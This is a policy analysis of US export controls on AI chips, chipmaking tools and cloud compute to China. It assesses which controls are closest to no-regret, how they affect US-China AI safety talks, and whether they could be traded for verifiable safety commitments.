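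On the other reading, the controls would harm talks on a serious agreement, one that limits training or admits inspectors. Such an agreement needs far more trust than the promises made so far. The two sides promised to talk, to warn each other of incidents they haven't defined, and to keep humans involved in decisions that neither government was likely to hand over completely. No inspector checks these promises and no company has to change what it does, so a government can make them to a rival it deeply distrusts.

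The record does not rule out damage to the talks. If the controls cut the chance of a five-year agreement from 10% to 7%, they would reduce the time available for safety overall, yet every meeting in the table could still have gone as it did. Detecting a change of that size from outcomes alone would take at least several hundred similar negotiations, and there has been only one. The record is somewhat better evidence against a large effect, such as Beijing refusing to talk at all while the controls lasted.

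The thin results also have causes unrelated to chips. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Trump has also resisted binding rules at home, and could hardly accept stricter ones from Beijing. Even without the controls, an American government with these views would probably have signed little more than it did.

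Comparing AI with subjects where chips matter little could help separate these explanations. Chinese and American police have jointly solved several drug cases and arrested dozens of suspects, according to the September list in Xinhua, so the controls do not prevent all practical cooperation. The two armed forces, however, had only agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If military talks remain as limited as the AI talks, rivalry between the two countries explains more than the controls do.

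In March 2024, while the controls were in force, leading Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and jointly proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Disagreement about the risks is therefore probably not what holds the governments back, though scientists can sign a statement without having to trust the other country's army.

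The best evidence would be what Beijing asks for when the talks turn to demanding commitments. If Chinese negotiators offered inspections or strict reporting deadlines in return for chips, the controls would clearly be an obstacle, and also a bargaining tool. If they refused even modest steps after Washington had eased the rules, other motives would be a stronger explanation. The subjects proposed for the November round are a good test, because deciding which incidents to report is a small commitment and requires no chips. Abiri's suggested next topic, what developers must do before they release a system, is also a good test.

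If China postponed AI meetings after new chip rules but not after disputes over farm goods, that would also suggest the controls were the cause, especially if it happened more than once. Beijing may have occasion to postpone meetings around two dates in early 2027. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and foreign data centres that already serve large Chinese customers need an American licence by 17 February.

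## Which controls come closest to no-regret, and what they can be traded for

Washington can keep some controls and drop others, so each kind should be assessed separately. Congress may soon make some of these choices. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December 2026 to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and that his was the last approval needed to add them. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act covers chips and rented computing power, the MATCH Act covers chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are.

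Whether a control comes close to no-regret depends on how much it slows a government that is racing, how much harm it does if the government is sincere, how heavily it relies on allies, and whether Washington could reverse its decision. Restoring a control lifted too soon is often much harder than lifting one that turned out to do harm.

### Chipmaking tools

Controls on lithography machines and other chipmaking tools slow a racing government the most over five or ten years, because Chinese factories still buy most of their equipment abroad. They do less in the next year or two, because those factories stocked up early.

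If China is sincere, the tool controls probably also do the most harm, because they restrict a whole industry, not only its AI customers. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay for the Asia Society, argues that BIS set the limits badly from the start, restricting logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres when leading factories were already making them at 7 and 5. He would lift the controls on memory factories altogether, which he says gave Chinese toolmakers a place to improve their machines and kept memory off the market during a worldwide shortage. The controls also forced American engineers out of Chinese factories, so American companies now know less about what happens there. Triolo is a partner at a consultancy that advises international companies, which tend to want fewer controls, but others have reported the same effect on Chinese toolmakers.

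Controls on chipmaking tools have one benefit even if the Chinese government is sincere. Inspectors can count AI chips more easily while a few cooperative companies make nearly all of them, and the controls prolong that period by slowing Chinese factories.

BIS could lift a tool control by publishing a new rule, but restoring it would achieve much less, because a lithography machine can run for twenty years or more and its Chinese owner would keep using it after relations soured. Restoring a control on servicing would have more effect, because the machines need foreign parts and engineers. Earlier versions of the MATCH Act would have banned servicing of restricted tools in China. The negotiated version would instead require companies such as ASML to seek American permission to service them, which Washington could grant and later withdraw.

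This control depends on allies more than any other. The bill targets ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and it would give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to align their rules with American ones. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. If the allies refused, Washington could claim authority over foreign machines that depend on American technology, as it already does for chips, but it would then be enforcing the policy against the governments whose help it most needs.

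### Finished chips and rented computing power

Controls on finished AI chips work faster than tool controls, but they also send customers to Huawei.

Washington can recover more easily from a mistaken sale of chips than from a mistaken sale of machines, because chips soon lose their relative value. If Beijing had let in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, China's computing power would have risen by about 30%. If the rest of China's stock doubled each year, the same chips would add 15% after one year and 7.5% after two. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the formula that converts a compute gap into time gives a benefit of a little over a month at first, about 19 days after one year and about ten days after two. The customers that Nvidia has lost to Huawei are harder to win back.

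Rented computing power is easier still to take back. A data centre can cut off a customer in a day, and no hardware stays in China, though the customer keeps any model it has already trained. Rental also lets outsiders see what the customer is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware-based ways to monitor AI computing, verify claims about it or enforce limits on it, and rates how ready each one is. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how much power they draw. In one test, software using such records recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

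A refusal to rent would therefore harm relations with a sincere government about as much as a refusal to sell, but a licence to rent gives away less. The November 2026 rule allows such licences, since BIS reviews applications case by case. BIS needs little legal help from allies, because the rule covers American chips even in foreign-made servers, however small their share of the product, according to Morrison Foerster. To enforce the rule, however, BIS would need Malaysia or Singapore to help find out who the real customers are.

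### Bans on military users

The Chinese government also uses this kind of control. In December 2024, it stopped sales of gallium and other metals to the United States and banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to American military users. It later suspended the measure on metals as part of the trade truce. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that Beijing has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, while the ban on military users remains in force.

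Beijing has therefore kept this control through a period of better relations, which suggests that it would not treat an equivalent American ban as proof of hostility. Triolo quotes a senior Chinese trade official who said in October 2025 that China could not have its rare earths "coming back to us in missile guidance systems". An American general would object to the military use of American chips for much the same reason. The ban has some value whether or not Beijing is sincere about AI safety, because even a sincere government has an army that might fight over Taiwan.

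However, the gain is small. A civilian company can buy chips and run models for the armed forces, and an exporter can't easily detect this. A ban on military users can also affect trade far beyond them. The 2007 rule that Liu and colleagues studied covered only goods for China's military, yet the affected firms' imports of those goods from the United States fell by almost 90%. The effect of a ban also depends heavily on who counts as military. The Pentagon has associated Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Tencent with China's armed forces, according to Triolo, and withdrew an updated list in February 2026 under pressure from the White House. A ban that covered most of China's large technology companies would cost about as much as a general ban.

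### Checking where chips are

The most promising location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a reply that takes t milliseconds must come from a chip within 150 × t kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A reply that arrives in eight milliseconds shows that the chip is not in Shanghai. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without stealing the key.

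*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that researchers have demonstrated a check of this kind on Nvidia's H100. The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require it. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require some security mechanism, which could be software, a chip feature or "periodic on-site audits". The final text may differ. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a company expecting an audit can move its chips before the auditors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors visit at short notice.

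At the end of November, Nvidia said that it would require a class of smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits, without waiting for the law to require it. A few days later, Jensen Huang told senators that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

If China's government is racing, better checks could add back at most roughly the lead now lost to smuggling, which is almost two months by Epoch AI's median estimate. The gain would come slowly, because checks on new exports do not find chips that smugglers have already delivered. The checks also don't stop a Chinese company from renting a chip that is in its approved location.

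The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American group that campaigns for the bill, claims the bill would have a benefit that doesn't depend on China's intentions. At present BIS must either restrict sales widely, which creates demand for Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. If BIS could see where chips went, it could safely approve more sales to countries such as Malaysia. Records of the chips' locations would also help inspectors check compliance with an AI agreement.

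One of opponents' two main objections is that a tracking function would give hackers a new way into the chips, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues. The risk is real, but its size depends on the design. A chip that only signs a number and returns it exposes much less than one that accepts remote commands.

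Chinese suspicion is the other problem. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over the H20, they cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. A year later Beijing denounced all three bills, including this one, as a threat to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Location checks would also make the chip controls more effective, so if those controls do harm when the Chinese government is sincere, the checks would increase that harm. The checks come closest to no-regret if BIS allows more sales at the same time.

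### How the five compare

| Control | Gain if China is racing | Cost if China is sincere | Reversibility | Reliance on allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Large but slow, because China can't yet make the best machines | Large, because it holds back a whole industry | Hard to restore once lifted, because machines last for decades; servicing is easier to stop | Very high: the Netherlands and Japan |
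| Finished AI chips | Moderate and quick | Moderate: lost sales and more customers for Huawei | Fairly easy to restore, because chips lose value in a few years | Low for sales, higher against smuggling |
| Rented computing power | Moderate and quick, mainly for training | Moderate if BIS refuses most licences, small if it grants them | Easiest, because access can end in a day | Moderate: countries that host data centres |
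| Military users | Small, because civilian companies can help the army | Very small if the list of military users is short | Easy | Low for AI chips |
| Location checks | Up to about two months, growing as new chips replace old ones | Small if sales expand, larger if the checks only tighten existing limits | Easy to stop; hard to add to chips already abroad | Moderate: host countries |

A short list of military users, and location checks combined with more sales, are the only controls with a reasonable chance of passing the no-regret test. Even these could narrowly fail, since some sales would be lost and Beijing might object. Controls on tools and finished chips, which matter most against a racing government, clearly fail.

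### Limits that move and bans that expire

Critics of the present rules often say that narrower controls would lower the regret. For controls of any kind this is nearly always true, but it proves less than it seems to. Take the invented payoffs from earlier, in which the controls gain 6 if China is racing and lose 4 if it is sincere. Suppose Washington applies only a fraction x of them, and that both effects shrink in proportion:

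regret if racing = 6 × (1 − x)

regret if sincere = 4 × x

The two regrets are equal when x is 0.6. The largest possible regret is then 2.4, compared with 4 for full controls and 6 for none, so Savage's rule favours a partial control. Expected value does not, because a half-sized control gains 3 or loses 2, and so is worth having only if the chance that China is sincere is below 60%, the same threshold as for full controls. Narrowing a control improves its expected value only if it reduces the expected loss by more than the expected gain.

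Triolo proposes a sliding limit that rises as chips improve, so that American companies can always sell China something older than their best. Part of its appeal is that a fixed limit tightens every year without anyone deciding that it should. If the best chips double their speed every 17 months, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the ratio of their speed to that of a chip at a fixed limit grows about 12-fold in five years. A sincere government would see that gap grow whatever it did. A sliding limit set 18 months behind the frontier would hold the ratio at about two to one.

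Such a limit restrains a racing government only weakly, since a buyer can make up for half the speed with twice as many chips. It would need a cap on quantity, like the one in the January 2026 rule. The threshold would also have to be set at the right level. Triolo suggests treating only Nvidia's Rubin or Feynman generations as advanced, although Feynman isn't due until 2028, and only factories at 3 or 2 nanometres. China could then buy chips like the B300 and the tools for the 7- and 5-nanometre production that SMIC is struggling to expand. That would remove most of the controls' benefits along with their downsides.

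Triolo also thinks a narrower definition would make Beijing more willing to talk about AI governance. The approval of the H200, a chip he puts more than 18 months behind the frontier, was a partial test of this, and Beijing kept most of the chips out. But the test wasn't fair, because BIS attached conditions that Triolo doubted Beijing would accept, such as revealing customers.

An expiry date forces the government to justify a control again and tells the other side that the control may end. Its effect depends on how likely renewal is. If a control lasts 18 months and the government renews it each time with probability r, its expected life is

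18 / (1 − r) months

That is three years if r is 0.5 and 15 years if r is 0.9. A Chinese planner who expected renewal would build the same factories as under a permanent ban. A racing government that didn't expect renewal could wait.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, to China for at least 18 months, which would prevent the president from trading those chips away until about the middle of 2028. The bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, so Beijing could not be sure that any relief the president promised would get through.

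### Chips in return for safety

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, proposed an arrangement modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which offered countries civilian nuclear technology under safeguards. The United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together keep chips from countries that might undercut the first two commitments. Others have since developed the idea. Ansari describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a British researcher, for an international AI agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a version aimed at China, Washington would relax controls as Beijing took safety steps that inspectors could confirm.

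Such an offer gives a sincere government both chips and an agreement it wanted anyway. Beijing would also see the controls differently, because it could end them by its own conduct, whereas under a permanent control China gets the same treatment whether it is careful or reckless.

A racing government could accept the deal, collect the chips and cheat. It might let inspectors into a few civilian data centres while training its most dangerous models elsewhere on Huawei chips. It might also delay the difficult steps while stockpiling the chips it received for the early ones.

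Whether the offer is wise depends on how often inspectors would catch this cheating. This example uses the same invented payoffs for the controls and assumes that the bargain is worth +3 with a sincere government. With a racing government, it is worth +5 if inspectors catch the cheating early enough to restore the controls, and −5 if they don't.

| Chance of catching a cheat early | Value if racing | Value if sincere | Offer beats controls if China's chance of being sincere is above |
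|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +3 | 46% |
| 90% | +4 | +3 | 22% |

If inspectors caught at least half of all cheating, the bargain would be no-regret on average, unlike the controls alone. But the example assumes that a sincere government would accept the bargain. It might refuse because inspections would expose military secrets, or because it expected the next American president to cancel the bargain. If it refused, the payoff to the United States would again be −4.

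Washington also has to offer something Beijing wants. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that finished chips have become a weak reward. It probably wants chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory much more, but tools would be the hardest for Washington to take back if the bargain failed. Rented computing power may be the best compromise. Chinese companies clearly want it, and the supplier can monitor how they use it and cut off access as soon as a promise is broken. BIS could make a large rental licence conditional on the Chinese developer testing its models for dangerous abilities before release and sharing the results.

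Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, opposes any bargain of this type. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wants narrow talks on testing models for extreme risks. Shanghai AI Lab has already built its own tests for such risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's. If Chinese researchers are doing this work because they are worried, Washington needn't offer concessions for it. Offering them could do harm by giving Beijing a reason to withhold safety measures until it got something in return.

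MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, likewise advise keeping export controls off the agenda of the AI talks. This makes sense for exchanges about testing, which demand little of either side, but it is less convincing for an agreement to slow down or admit inspectors. A government that feared AI might still refuse such an agreement while the other side was holding back its industry.

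### What Washington has received for easing controls

As far as the public record shows, the United States has never traded a control for a safety commitment. China raised the subject in Geneva in 2024. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy officials who wanted the controls lifted, and Washington refused to trade chips for safety. Neither the nuclear statement that followed in Lima nor the published results of the September 2026 summit included any relief from chip controls. The nearest equivalent is the January 2026 rule's requirement that H200 buyers screen their customers and limit who receives their models' weights. Those conditions bind companies and are meant to stop misuse by hostile users, but they do not require anyone to make a model safer.

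Washington has instead eased controls in exchange for minerals and money. In May 2025 it told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, and it lifted the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume rare-earth exports. Those exports had slowed because on 4 April, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China had begun requiring licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them.

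The next exchange began with the September 2025 rule on subsidiaries. Until then, BIS had to add each subsidiary to its blacklist separately, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted one. The rule extended the blacklist to every business at least half owned by listed companies, which added thousands of firms at once.

The effects spread quickly to an ally. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belonged to a listed Chinese company. At the end of September the Dutch government took control of it, citing serious management failures. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which left carmakers in several countries short of parts. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls that also covered goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much as the American rules cover foreign chips. Triolo traces China's licensing system back to 2022, so the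 subsidiaries rule probably affected the timing of China's controls more than their design.

The one-year suspensions that Trump and Xi agreed in Busan have been followed by shorter ones. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones the subsidiaries rule until 10 January 2027. China announced a matching two-month extension on the same day as BIS, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The wider truce may depend on a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi this year, which AsiaOne expects at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

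The subsidiaries rule worked as a bargaining tool only in a limited sense. Washington gave up a new control in exchange for the removal of a new Chinese one, which left both countries roughly where they had been in September 2025. China's April licensing system stayed in place, and Triolo expects it to limit what Washington can do to China for a decade. That limit is a disadvantage for Washington whatever Beijing intends, and it may outlast the control that was supposed to provide the leverage.

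Washington received money for relaxing its controls on finished chips, including a 25% share of H200 sales. Chatham House calls this payment a tariff, which the government can charge because the chips enter the United States for testing before they go to China. Nvidia's sales of older chips to China were $2.4 billion in its latest reported quarter, so the payment on them could not have exceeded about $600 million. That is a small return for undoing most of the 2023 rules, and Beijing promised nothing in exchange.

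### Is it better to trade early?

Chatham House argues that chips are a poor bargaining tool because smuggling, better algorithms and the growing importance of putting AI to use erode the advantage they give. It adds that Washington's policy has changed too often for allies to plan around it. These changes also make relief worth less to Beijing, since the next announcement might cancel it. Chatham House would instead rely on several layers of control, agreed jointly with allies, including limits on very large training runs and checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud.

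One could accept all of this and conclude that Washington should trade the controls soon, before they lose their value. Ansari gives a technical reason to hurry. Chips could one day contain meters that count their calculations, which would let inspectors confirm that a country was respecting a limit on training. Ansari cites estimates that developing the meters would take between 18 months and four years, and getting them into enough chips another four years. That puts widespread use between late 2031 and 2034. The United States and its allies can insist on the meters only while they make most of the world's advanced chips, so the work has to start well before China can do without those chips.

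But the case for trading the controls early is weaker than it looks. As China's own chips improve, Washington gets less from keeping the controls, and Beijing gains less from their removal. If the critical years for AI are the late 2020s, the controls are most useful against a racing government now, so Washington would also give up the most by trading them now. An early trade makes sense only if Beijing offers commitments that inspectors can check and that are worth more to Washington than the controls.

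Some controls also lose their bargaining value faster than others. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for H200s because it was building its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind". If he is right, Beijing may already be unwilling to make concessions for finished chips, while chipmaking tools keep their bargaining value for years. Washington would then have offered the H20 and the H200 for cash while they still had bargaining value.

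Bessent has also suggested that the lead matters more than the chips. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes him as doubting that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were "this far ahead of us", though he didn't say how much of the lead he credits to the controls. A lead can bring Beijing to the talks without Washington giving anything up, but Washington can't trade it for a promise as it can trade a licence.

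For now, inspectors would have to rely on existing sources such as cloud records, electricity use and visits to data centres, which are good enough to support small bargains. The suspended subsidiaries rule might be one of the easier things for Washington to offer, because it has done without the rule since November 2025 and extending the suspension would send no chips to China. In return, Washington could ask for a deadline for reporting serious AI incidents. Beijing would probably answer that it had already suspended its rare-earth controls in exchange for the rule's suspension.
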